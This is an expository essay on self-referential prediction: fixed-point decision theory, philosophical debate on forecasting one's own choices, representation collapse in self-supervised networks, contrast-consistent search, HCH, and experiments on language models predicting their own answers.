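Demski's fixed-point decision theory, FixDT for short, builds on an idea of Garrabrant's and accepts the circularity from the start. The agent's beliefs take the form of a map b. For each probability distribution p that the agent could adopt, b(p) is the distribution that the agent thinks would then be correct. So b is the agent's own estimate of its response function. The agent follows two rules:

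- It may adopt p only if b(p) = p.
- If several distributions pass, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

With the robot's arm, b(p) = p, so every forecast p is a fixed point. The expected takings, 5 + 5p dollars, are highest at p = 1, so the robot takes the $10 bill. It compares possible forecasts, and it would act according to whichever one it adopted. This avoids the spurious proof because the robot never evaluates taking a bill that it is certain not to take.

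FixDT applies to more than actions. On an ordinary question, b is constant and the agent has nothing to choose. But suppose a placebo can cure a patient's illness, provided the patient believes it will work. Either belief about the placebo would be accurate if the patient held it, so the patient may as well choose the one that leads to recovery.

An earlier sketch of Garrabrant's idea uses this example and considers the objection that an agent able to choose its beliefs should choose the one with the best consequences, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose a climber's chance of a safe descent is 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is her confidence that she will get down safely, because confidence makes her careless. Her confidence is accurate only at 0.6, but if she were sure she would fall, her chance would be 0.9. However, if she adopts that belief because it leads to a 0.9 chance, she really expects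 0.9, and at that level of confidence her chance is only 0.45.

The idea also gives agents a reason to randomise in games. If the other players know an agent's strategy, the agent's beliefs about its own action affect what they do, and a mixed forecast may be the best one available. In ordinary decision theory, by contrast, an agent never gains by tossing a coin between two options. If one player picks its best fixed point and the other plays a best response, they reach the equilibrium that is best for the first player. The outcome is unclear if both players pick their best fixed points.

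FixDT doesn't need a separate list of possible actions, because an arm is just a part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities. This makes the theory elegant, but the agent has to learn which parts of the world respond, and how.

### Learning what the agent controls

Suppose the robot doesn't know how its arm works. The true hypothesis is that the arm takes the 10 with the forecast probability p. A false hypothesis is that the arm takes it with probability p/2. If the false hypothesis has weight w, the combined map is

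b(p) = (1 − w)p + wp/2 = (1 − w/2)p.

Its only fixed point is 0, however small w is. The robot therefore forecasts that it will take the 5, and takes it. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so neither gains weight, and the robot never finds out that it could have taken the 10. Demski gives the general form of this problem and regards it as a reason for pessimism about FixDT, but not as a proof that FixDT can't work.

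The robot can do better if its arm exaggerates the forecast, for example by following the S-shaped curve 3p² − 2p³, which turns a forecast of 0.9 into a probability of 0.972. With a weight of 0.1 on the same false hypothesis, the combined map has fixed points at 0, about 0.56 and about 0.94. The robot chooses 0.94 because it earns the most. The arm then takes the 10 about 99 per cent of the time, as the true hypothesis predicted, while the false one predicted 47 per cent. The true hypothesis therefore gains weight, and the forecast rises towards 1. But if the false hypothesis starts with a weight above 0.2, 0 is again the only fixed point and the robot never takes the 10.

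The difference is that 1 is an attractive fixed point of the S-shaped curve, meaning that a forecast close to 1 produces a probability even closer to 1. Demski suggests that agents may be able to learn attractive fixed points but not repulsive ones, which nearby forecasts move away from. This could be a serious limitation, because the attractive ones may be terrible and the repulsive ones excellent. In his example, a news network always sees about 5 per cent more bank runs than it forecasts. If it forecasts last week's total each week, 100 runs become 105 and then about 110. Zero runs would be a correct forecast, but the forecasts keep moving away from it.

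The network could publish a figure 10 per cent below last week's total. If readers believed it, the number of runs would fall by 5.5 per cent a week. But the network would no longer be forecasting honestly, and the number would start rising again once readers learned to correct for the bias.

One commenter asked why settling for attractive fixed points would be bad, and sketched how an agent might learn with them. The agent observes two systems. It controls one and the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If the first system's record is biased and the second's looks like coin tosses, the agent gives more weight to the hypothesis that it controls the first. It can then choose a forecast that uses this control. The method fails with repulsive fixed points.

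Another commenter doubted that the learning problem mattered much, comparing it to the way people may never discover that some bizarre ritual creates utopia. The commenter added that an agent can explore. Demski accepted the comparison but replied that an agent that obeys the first rule can try only forecasts that it already believes to be fixed points. In the example with p/2, the only such forecast is 0. The commenter answered that results at one forecast can change the agent's beliefs about others, which may give it new forecasts to try. This works if the agent has several forecasts to start from, but not if it has only one.

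Commenters also asked how the agent finds a fixed point. Demski answered that FixDT assumes an exhaustive search or some other procedure that is sure to find one. Repeatedly applying the map is sure to converge to one if the map is a contraction, which means it shrinks the distance between any two beliefs by at least a fixed factor, as 0.3 + 0.5p does. But a contraction has exactly one fixed point, so the agent has no other fixed points to choose from.

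Designers could use this to make the best action the only fixed point. Suppose the arm takes the 10 with probability (1 + p)/2, halfway between the forecast and certainty. Then only p = 1 is accurate, and repeated forecasts approach it from any starting value. Demski considered "friendly actuators" of this kind, borrowing from active inference, a theory in which agents act on predictions that are biased towards success. He objected that the arm then has to favour the better bill, which moves part of the decision into the arm.

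### Can people forecast a choice they are still making?

Philosophers have debated whether someone who is still deciding can assign probabilities to their options. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis, that deliberating agents don't assign their options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that they assign them no probabilities. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, traces his version to a 1977 paper and calls it the "no probabilities for acts" principle.

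Spohn's early argument concerns bets. If probabilities are prices for bets, as in logical induction, what matters is the ratio of price to prize. Rabinowicz reconstructs how this breaks down when people bet on their own actions. Suppose somebody offers an agent bets on taking the 5:

| Price | Prize if the agent takes the 5 | Price ÷ prize | Total from betting and taking the 5 | Better than taking the 10 without a bet? |
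|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $10 | 0.4 | $11 | yes |
| $94 | $100 | 0.94 | $11 | yes |
| $1 | $5 | 0.2 | $9 | no |

The agent accepts a bet at 0.94 and refuses one at 0.2, although the second has much better odds. Only the net gain matters, because the agent can make sure it wins. So there is no ratio at which the agent switches from accepting to refusing, and if a probability is such a ratio, the agent has no probability of taking the 5.

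*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) considers a bet on the agent's own choice. Suppose an agent can take 5 or 10, and a bet pays $1 if it takes the 10. At any price below $1, its best plan is to buy the bet and take the 10. If the highest price it would pay is read as a probability, the agent is certain that it will take the 10. Levi argues that taking the 5 is then no longer a real possibility for the agent, so the rules of rational choice have nothing to rule out. He rejects the probability to keep those rules useful. He claims only that such probabilities are a "useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation, not that people can't have them or that having them is contradictory.

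Rabinowicz objected that a person's willingness to take a bet together with an action doesn't show what bet the person would accept on its own. An agent who had doubts about taking the 10 might be wary of paying nearly a dollar to bet on it. Levi replied that someone who is choosing controls the combination of bet and action, and so needn't have such doubts. He held that a bet on its own belongs to cases where the person is only predicting.

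In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake. The bet affects whether he falls asleep, so it can't measure the probability he assigned before the offer. He also denies that rational agents must be certain of choosing the best option. They may doubt their own rationality, or be sure they will choose well and still need time to work out which option is best.

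Hájek adds that people usually have plenty of evidence about their choices, including how they chose in the past and which way they are leaning. It would be odd if a diner could estimate the chance of ordering red wine before opening the wine list and after ordering, but not in between. According to Hájek, James Joyce goes further and holds that an agent's will produces evidence about the action that outweighs everything an onlooker knows.

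The robot with the obedient arm tests these positions. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to taking the 10, the arm takes the 10 with probability 0.7, so the forecast is correct. This counts against the claim that an agent can't have meaningful probabilities for its options, unless one insists that the robot isn't deliberating. The weaker claim, that such probabilities don't help with choosing, still holds, because a forecast of 0.2 would be equally correct and so the forecast gives the robot no reason to take either bill. Spohn holds that a person normally forms an intention from beliefs and desires first, and may then infer that they will act on it, but that this belief plays no role in forming the intention. The robot's forecast instead comes first and determines what it does.

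Joyce's view describes the robot almost perfectly, because the robot's forecast provides the best possible evidence for itself. But this evidence justifies the forecast only after the robot has adopted it, and it would have justified any other forecast equally well. A person who goes on to compare the options can safely use Hájek's evidence from past choices, but the same kind of evidence would leave the robot unable to break a habit. After taking the 5 a hundred times, the robot would predict that it will take the 5, take it, and so add to the evidence for the same prediction.

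Hájek reports a compromise by Huw Price, who suggests that deliberating agents may have these probabilities but keep them from guiding the decision. The robot can't do this, because its forecast decides its action. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that much of the dispute is about words, and that Joyce and his opponents largely agree once they settle what "intention", "prediction" and "belief" mean. That seems right about the robot, in which one internal state is both intention and prediction. But *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) argues that Hájek overlooks a real puzzle about how someone deciding what to do can take account of evidence about what they are likely to do.

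### When a self-forecast affects the decision

The debate would matter little to decision theory if probabilities for one's own actions were always useless. Hájek's main counterexample to the claim that they are useless is Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent uses them to reach a decision. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes a simple version. The agent starts undecided, calculates the expected value of each action, and shifts probability towards the better one. It then recalculates with the new probabilities. If the agent knows what the bills are worth, its probability of taking the 10 rises to 1 from any starting value above 0. The agent forecasts its action throughout, but the payoffs determine which way the forecast moves.

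An agent's forecast of its own action matters more in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. If you are undecided, either choice is strong evidence about what the predictor did. As you become more certain what you will do, you can already infer from your leaning most of what the predictor could have known, so the choice adds less evidence.

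Let q be your current probability of taking both boxes, and let D be the amount by which taking only the closed box raises the probability that it contains the million. On the evidential theory, which counts an action as evidence, taking only the closed box has the higher expected value when D is above 0.001, because a 0.001 chance of a million dollars is worth $1,000. Suppose for illustration that D = 3.2q(1 − q), which is 0.8 when q is 1/2 and falls to 0 at both ends. If you start undecided, with q at 1/2, deliberation lowers q to about 0.0003, where D is 0.001, and stops there. If q starts above about 0.9997, it rises to 1 instead. Where deliberation ends therefore depends on what you expected of yourself at the start.

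Levi wouldn't accept this as a counterexample. If deliberating agents have no probabilities for their actions, he argues, Newcomb's problem in this form isn't a proper decision problem. Rabinowicz shows how hard it can be to keep such probabilities out. Suppose you believe that the predictor will have predicted your choice with probability 0.9, whichever you make, and that you will do what it predicted with probability 0.9, whichever that was. Let P be the probability that you take one box and R the probability that the predictor expects it. Then

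P = 0.9R + 0.1(1 − R) and R = 0.9P + 0.1(1 − P).

The only solution is P = R = 1/2, so your beliefs about the predictor determine the probability you assign to your own action. If the predictor is perfect, both equations become P = R, so any shared value from 0 to 1 is a solution. Rabinowicz doesn't think this refutes the evidential theory, which needs only the probabilities of consequences given actions.

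### Hearing the forecast from someone else

An agent may also hear a forecast of its choice from someone who knows more than it does. In "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960), Donald MacKay imagined a scientist who has complete knowledge of a person's brain and calculates what the person will choose. The calculation may be correct as long as the person doesn't hear it, but believing it would change the brain in a way the calculation did not allow for. The scientist might find a forecast that would come true if the person believed it, which is a fixed point. MacKay argued that the person would not necessarily be mistaken to reject even this forecast, because it is guaranteed to be correct only if the person believes it.

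The robot is the clearest case. The forecasts "You will take the 5" and "You will take the 10" are each true if the robot accepts them, so it would make no error by rejecting either in favour of the other. The argument is weaker for an agent that takes the 10 whatever anyone tells it. Believing the forecast may change the agent's internal state, as MacKay insisted, but it doesn't change which bill the agent takes, so "You will take the 10" is true whether or not the agent believes it, and rejecting it is a mistake.

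*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related thesis that if an agent is free to choose, its action cannot always be predicted, even with full information and no randomness in how it decides. Even if an agent does the opposite of whatever prediction it hears, a forecast can still be right if the agent doesn't hear it.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent sometimes does what a reliable predictor tells it that it will do, the predictor can control it by choosing which of the consistent forecasts to announce. Telling the robot that it will take the 5, for example, is enough to make it do so. An agent can prevent this because it determines how it responds to forecasts. If it takes the 10 regardless of the forecast, the forecast no longer affects its action, and a truthful predictor can announce only the 10. But to adopt that policy, the agent must already have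 a reason to prefer the 10.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink. You know this in advance, so predicting that you will drink doesn't give you the intention. Spohn's solution is to decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider. The reward is then a reason for the decision, and your forecast that you will drink is correct because you have decided to.

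Changing the payoffs can show whether an agent's forecast reports a decision or replaces one. Suppose a 5-dollar bill always lies on the left and a 10-dollar bill on the right, and two agents have always predicted that they will take the right-hand bill. One compares the bills before making its forecast, while the other has an arm that follows the forecast. If a 1-dollar bill then replaces the 10, the first agent predicts that it will take the 5 and takes it. The second still predicts that it will take the right-hand bill, and takes the 1. Both agents predict their own actions correctly before and after the change.

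## Neural networks trained to match their own outputs

The robot makes its forecast true by moving its arm to match. A neural network that learns to predict its own output can similarly lower its error by making that output easier to predict. The easiest output to predict is a constant, and a network that settles on one is said to have collapsed.

Engineers train networks to predict their own outputs because the method needs no labels. An encoder turns a photograph into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. To train it, engineers make two versions of the photograph by cropping or recolouring it, then have a smaller network, the predictor, predict the vector of one version from the vector of the other. Ideally, the vector keeps what the two versions share, such as the dog, and drops what differs, such as the lighting. An agent can learn in the same way by predicting the vector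 of its next observation. Many recent designs of this kind are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

### An encoder that ignores its input

Let E(x) be the vector for input x, let y be the related or later input, and let F be the predictor. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the average squared distance between prediction and target:

loss = average of ‖F(E(x)) − E(y)‖².

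Suppose the encoder maps every input to the same vector c, and the predictor maps c to c. The prediction and target are then both c, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. But a program that receives only these vectors can't distinguish a dog from a lorry.

As *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) points out, the encoder appears on both sides of the condition, so constant outputs satisfy it for the same reason they satisfied the self-prediction equation. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) compare this with networks that learn to predict an agent's future rewards. Those networks also learn partly from their own later predictions, but each target includes a reward that the agent actually received. The loss above has no such term to rule out constant outputs.

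Collapse can also be partial, with vectors that still differ but vary along only a few of the available dimensions. Training on text encourages this. After "She poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are plausible. If the encoder gives them different vectors, some prediction error is unavoidable, so giving them the same vector lowers the loss. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that predicting vectors for text always involves this trade-off between keeping words distinct and reducing prediction error.

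Partial collapse can be mistaken for progress because it can make a network's outputs easier to predict. *JEPA Policy* (2026) trains robots to imitate demonstrations by predicting both the demonstrator's action and the vector of a future observation. When the experimenters removed the action part of the loss, the future vectors shrank to a 24-dimensional subspace. Yet the predictor's first choice in a test of identifying the correct future vector was right 97.6 per cent of the time, up from 52.5 per cent in normal training. Predicting the demonstrator's actions had kept the vectors from shrinking in this way, and without that task the network predicted its own outputs more accurately because they varied in fewer dimensions.

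### Contrasting each example with others

One way to remove the constant solution is to contrast examples, by training the network to distinguish the matching vector from the vectors of other inputs. If a batch contains 256 candidates, a constant encoder gives them all the same vector, so the network can do no better than assign each a probability of 1/256. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct match, is then about 5.5, while a perfect match would have a loss of zero.

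The drawback is that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the batch size, and a batch of 256 images already contains 32,640. Contrastive methods also typically need large batches, a stored bank of earlier examples or a careful choice of which examples to contrast. They are still used, and *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) relies on a contrastive term to prevent collapse in a model that predicts the effects of actions.

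### Stopping the gradient through the target

Training calculates how a small change in each weight of the network would affect the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. This direction comes from the gradient. Changing the encoder affects both the prediction and the target, and an ordinary gradient counts both effects. A stop-gradient treats the target as a fixed list of numbers during the calculation. Training then moves the prediction towards the target without also moving the target to suit the prediction. (The target still changes from step to step, because the same encoder produces it.)

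SimSiam, which Chen and He introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), uses a stop-gradient and no contrasting examples. It reached 67.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to −1, its lowest possible value, and accuracy fell to the chance level of 0.1 per cent.

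A small example shows what the stop-gradient does. Suppose that each input is a single number, that the encoder multiplies it by w, and that the predictor multiplies the result by p. The inputs x and y average zero, x² and y² average 1, and xy averages 0.8. The loss is then

w²(p² − 1.6p + 1).

It is zero when w = 0, because the encoder then outputs 0 for every input. For any other w, the best predictor is p = 0.8. The gradient determines how fast w changes:

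| Predictor | Ordinary gradient | With a stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | w shrinks at rate 0.9w | w grows at rate 0.3w |
| p = 0.8 | w shrinks at rate 0.72w | w stays the same |
| p = 1 | w shrinks at rate 0.8w | w shrinks at rate 0.4w |

An ordinary gradient shrinks w towards 0 whatever the predictor. With a stop-gradient, w stays the same if the predictor is the best available, but still shrinks if the predictor only copies its input (p = 1). *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) recounts Chen and He's argument that a predictor that copies its input also cancels out the stop-gradient in SimSiam.

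So the stop-gradient does not remove the constant solution, which still has zero loss. It only makes training unlikely to reach it.

### Why the vectors keep their variety

Tang and colleagues prove a general version of the case p = 0.8. Suppose the world has finitely many states. Let Φ be a table in which each row is one state's vector of k numbers. The predictor is a matrix P, so the predictions form the table A = ΦP. Let G be the table of rates at which the loss changes with each entry of A when the targets are held fixed, and let ᵀ mean swapping rows and columns.

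1. Suppose P is always the best predictor for the current Φ. No small change to P can then lower the loss, which means that ΦᵀG = 0.
2. With a stop-gradient, Φ affects the loss only through A, so training changes Φ at the rate −GPᵀ.
3. Multiplying this rate by Φᵀ gives −ΦᵀGPᵀ, which is zero by step 1.
4. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is the product in step 3 plus its transpose, so it is zero too.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ gives the lengths of the columns of Φ and the angles between them. Training can therefore rotate the columns together, but it can't shrink them or make two different columns line up.

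The theorem still allows collapse when each vector is a single number. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a world with two states switches between them with probability 0.9 at every step. If the encoder initially gives the first state 1 and the second state 0, both numbers move to about 0.71 under their equations. The column still has length 1, as the theorem requires, but the encoder no longer distinguishes the states. This can't happen with two or more columns that start in different directions, because giving every state the same vector would make the columns parallel.

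To test the two conditions, Tang and colleagues trained vectors of two numbers in 100 randomly generated worlds. The columns started at right angles but began to line up when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the best predictor. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps, and with steps of realistic size the vectors tended to collapse partially.

### A slowly updated copy as the target

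*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) describes BYOL, a method that trains one network to predict the output vectors of a second. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's weights. According to the paper's abstract, BYOL reached 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without using contrasting examples.

The slow copy doesn't remove the constant solution either. If the first network gave every image the same vector for long enough, its copy would do the same and the loss would be zero. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* acknowledges that the objective allows such solutions but reports that training did not converge to them.

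Researchers have disagreed about which component prevents collapse. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts that Grill and colleagues considered the slow copy essential, while Chen and He found the stop-gradient critical. Chen and He's method, SimSiam, avoids collapse without a slow copy, so a slow copy isn't always necessary. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) proposes that the gradient pushes vectors away from their common average. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) mentions another explanation, that the predictor acts as a hidden penalty on vectors that vary too little.

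A frozen target network removes the constant solution if its output vectors differ between inputs, because no constant prediction can match them all. The target network has to be trained first, though. *VJEPA* (2026) proves a similar result, that a collapsed encoder cannot be optimal if the targets differ and the predictor can use differences in its input. The theorem covers a frozen target network with varied outputs. If the target network follows the encoder, the targets may become identical, and the theorem no longer applies.

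### Penalising outputs that vary too little

Designers can instead add a loss term that penalizes outputs that vary too little. VICReg, for example, requires each number in the output vector to vary across a batch and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. A constant encoder's outputs don't vary, so it incurs the penalty and is no longer a best solution.

Requirements on variances and correlations still allow odd arrangements. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) gives an example in which two numbers are uncorrelated and each follows a bell curve, but the points they describe all lie on two crossing lines. The paper's stricter penalty, SIGReg, chooses random directions, measures how far each vector in a batch extends along them, and penalises any departure in these measurements from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the vectors follow such a curve in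 every direction, they have an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which is spread equally in all directions.

With the settings in LeJEPA's published code, the SIGReg penalty is about 105 for a batch of 256 all-zero vectors and averages about 1.06 for vectors drawn at random from the target distribution. This difference is large enough to remove the constant solution.

Balestriero and LeCun report that removing the predictor and the slow copy from earlier methods reduces accuracy to chance, but that LeJEPA works without either. Its highest reported accuracy on ImageNet is 79 per cent. About 50 network designs, trained on ten categories of image, all reached between 91.5 and 95 per cent. Networks with lower LeJEPA loss also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 85 per cent. In the SimSiam experiment, by contrast, the network that had learned nothing had the lowest possible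 loss.

SIGReg is much weaker against partial collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 vectors that had 64 numbers each but varied in fewer than 64 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. When they used SIGReg as a statistical test that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of isotropic batches, it accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90 per cent of those confined to 32.

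Their explanation is that partial collapse makes the vectors' spread vary with direction, but so does chance in a small batch. If r of d dimensions are usable, the variance of the spread across random directions is 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), which is about 0.010 for r = 48 and d = 64. In a batch of N vectors, chance alone produces a variance of about 2/N, or 0.008 for N = 256. Checking more directions doesn't help, because neither variance depends on the number checked. With 1,024 vectors, the variance from chance falls to 0.002 and SIGReg rejects the batches.

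Das and Chaudhari built these batches deliberately, but they also found that encoders trained with LeJEPA effectively used far fewer dimensions than were available. Their alternative, PolarReg, checks the lengths of the vectors separately from the angles between them. On ImageNet, it matched LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and reached a final accuracy 1.8 percentage points higher.

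Das and Chaudhari also dispute the choice of an isotropic Gaussian as the target. Balestriero and LeCun chose it because it minimises the worst-case error over all the tasks for which people might use the vectors, but Das and Chaudhari reply that natural tasks have more structure than the worst case. Matching two versions of an ambiguous image also gives a smaller error if its vectors are short, so training for prediction tends to link a vector's length to its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. On a version of ImageNet with 100 categories, SIGReg reached 78.92 per cent accuracy. Checking lengths, angles and their independence gave 79.98 per cent, and dropping the independence requirement raised this to 81.00 per cent.

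Varied vectors can still be uninformative. An encoder that memorised a random vector for each photograph, and gave it to both versions of the photograph, would have no prediction error and would pass SIGReg. It resembles the predictor that tossed a coin for each question and reported its answers accurately. A network can do this only for photographs it has memorised, so it is unlikely to happen on large datasets. *PhyLatent* (2026) finds a milder problem that does occur in practice, in which a model can avoid collapse overall but still blur physical differences that a robot needs for planning.

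### A classifier that answers one half

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the unsupervised classifier of a language model's activations, also had to rule out a constant answer. If p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, its loss on that question is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)².

The first term measures consistency and the second penalises indecision.

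| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A constant output of 0.5 makes the first term zero and a constant output of 0 makes the second term zero, but neither constant makes both zero. A classifier that gives both versions the same probability has a loss of at least 0.2, which it reaches by answering 0.4. The loss is zero only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

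But the classifier can still reach zero loss with another constant solution, which is to answer yes to every question by giving 1 to every version that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every version that ends in "No". To prevent this, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions. The classifier adds a constant b to a weighted sum of the activations, and gives a probability above 1/2 if the total is positive. After the subtraction, the average total is b in both groups. Always answering yes would require a positive total for every "Yes" version and a negative total for every "No" version, which is impossible when the two groups have the same average.

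With these precautions, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five language models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias. A classifier trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. When the experimenters put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose slightly from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

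These results show that CCS often found something related to truth in those datasets, although nothing in the loss requires it. The original experiments kept the lowest-loss run out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues proved that irrelevant features can also reach zero loss, so choosing the run with the lowest loss can't identify the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes subtracting the averages as removing the most prominent difference between the two versions. The next most prominent difference may have nothing to do with what the model knows.

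### A machine that imitates someone who consults it

A network's outputs can also determine its targets indirectly, through a person. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a machine that answers every question as a particular person would if that person could consult the machine. He calls it HCH, a recursive acronym for the title, and proposes it as a precise way to define a person's considered judgement.

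Let M(q) be the machine's answer to question q, and let H(q, M) be the person's answer when they can consult M. The machine imitates the person perfectly when

M(q) = H(q, M) for all q.

The number of solutions depends on how the person uses the machine.

| What the person does | Machines that satisfy the equation |
|---|---|
| Ignores the machine | one |
| Passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply | all |
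| Asks a yes/no question and gives the opposite answer | none |
| Splits the question into smaller ones and answers the smallest unaided | one |

If the person passes the question to the machine and repeats its reply, then H(q, M) = M(q), and the equation becomes M(q) = M(q). A machine that always says "yes" then imitates the person perfectly, and so does one that picks its answers at random, provided it always gives the same answer to the same question. Training can't improve either machine, because every example from the person copies the machine's own output.

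A few unaided answers change this. Suppose the person answers a random tenth of the questions without help and gives the machine's answer to the rest. If h is the probability that the person says yes when unaided, and m is the probability that the machine says yes, perfect imitation requires m = 0.1h + 0.9m. So m = h, and the machine ends up only as good as the person is alone. Each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, which leaves about a tenth of the original error after 22 rounds.

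Splitting questions into smaller ones can rule out constant solutions. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of a long list. They cut the list in half, ask the machine for the total of each half and add the two answers. If the list has only one number, they read it out. A machine that always gives the same answer fails, because that answer is wrong for most one-number lists. Whatever machine training starts from, it produces correct answers for single numbers after one round, for pairs after two and for lists of up to 1,024 numbers after eleven.

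This works because each question leads only to smaller ones. If questions can lead back to themselves, other solutions may appear. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined a "universal answer", a message so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it as their own reply. A machine that returns this message to every question perfectly imitates a person who always consults the machine. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions in such cases. He wrote that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a training method to find the right one by itself.

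## Language models asked to predict their own answers

To check whether a language model predicts its own answers correctly, experimenters can ask it both a question x and "What do you answer to x?", then compare the replies. Whether this check is circular depends on how they ask.

### Two conversations instead of one

Suppose somebody asks a model, "How many words are in your reply?" The replies "One", "Two words" and "There are three" are all correct, while "Two" is wrong. The question has many fixed points because it is about the reply the model is writing, and the asker can learn only the reply's length from any of them.

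The standard test uses two separate conversations. In one, the model gets an ordinary prompt, such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", and answers "Togo". In the other, the model must name the second character of the response it would give to the same prompt. The correct reply is "o".

The model carries no memory from one conversation to the other, so its prediction can't influence its answer. The experimenters also run the country prompt at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable next piece of text. Its answer then depends only on the prompt, so predicting it is an ordinary prediction problem. *Looking Inward*, the source of this example, notes that psychologists can't separate prediction from behavior so cleanly. In one study, participants said how they would act in a moral dilemma and faced a real version of it one to two weeks later, but people don't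 easily forget what they have said.

If the experimenters had asked "What would your output be?", the model could have ignored the words around the prompt and just answered the prompt. Its two replies would have matched even though it had never answered the question about itself. Asking for one property of the response prevents this. The models also had to reply at once, without writing out their reasoning, because a model that could write down "Togo" would only have to read off the "o".

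### Two models, one set of answers

*Looking Inward* tests whether a model knows anything about itself that another model couldn't learn from examples. When Llama 70B is the model to predict, the experiment runs as follows:

1. Collect Llama 70B's answers to prompts from six datasets, which include unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, sequences of countries and multiple-choice science questions.
2. Fine-tune Llama 70B, meaning continue its training, on about 30,000 questions about properties of its answers, each with the correct reply.
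3. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama 70B's answers.
4. Ask both models to predict Llama 70B's answers to prompts from six other datasets, such as sequences of animals and unfinished sentences from stories.

If Llama 70B had learned about itself only from the examples, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama 70B's answers at least as well. GPT-4o did much worse, and Llama 70B did much worse than GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o's answers.

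| Model predicted | By itself, before fine-tuning | By itself, after fine-tuning | By the other model, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Greater ability can't explain both gaps, because they run in opposite directions. A shortage of examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's result either, because in a separate series of runs its accuracy in predicting Llama 70B levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. Telling GPT-4o that the questions concerned another model raised its accuracy in predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9 to 35.7 per cent, while GPT-4 scored 48.6 per cent on itself. GPT-3.5 was the exception, as it predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models predicted it.

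The rise from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent is harder to interpret. Models without fine-tuning refused roughly half of the questions about themselves, and the experimenters counted each refusal as an error. Fine-tuning therefore partly taught the models to reply. The comparison between two fine-tuned models largely avoids this problem, because both complied with most requests.

### Guessing the commonest answer

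Suppose a model answers 100 animal prompts with "cat" 60 times, "bear" 30 times and "bat" 10 times. A predictor that always gives "a" as the second character of the model's answer would be right 70 times. A self-prediction score of 70 per cent would therefore be no evidence of self-knowledge.

*Looking Inward* accordingly compares each score with that of a predictor that always gives the commonest reply, worked out separately for each model, dataset and property. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as this constant predictor. Afterwards they beat it on average, though not on every property. GPT-4o's accuracy after fine-tuning varied widely:

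| Property of its own answer | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether it is one of two listed options | 92.3% |
| Whether it takes a described ethical stance, such as seeking wealth | 86.8% |
| Whether it starts with a vowel | 74.4% |
| Its first word | 63.2% |
| Whether it is an even number | 60.7% |
| Its second character | 49.8% |
| Its third word | 8.8% |

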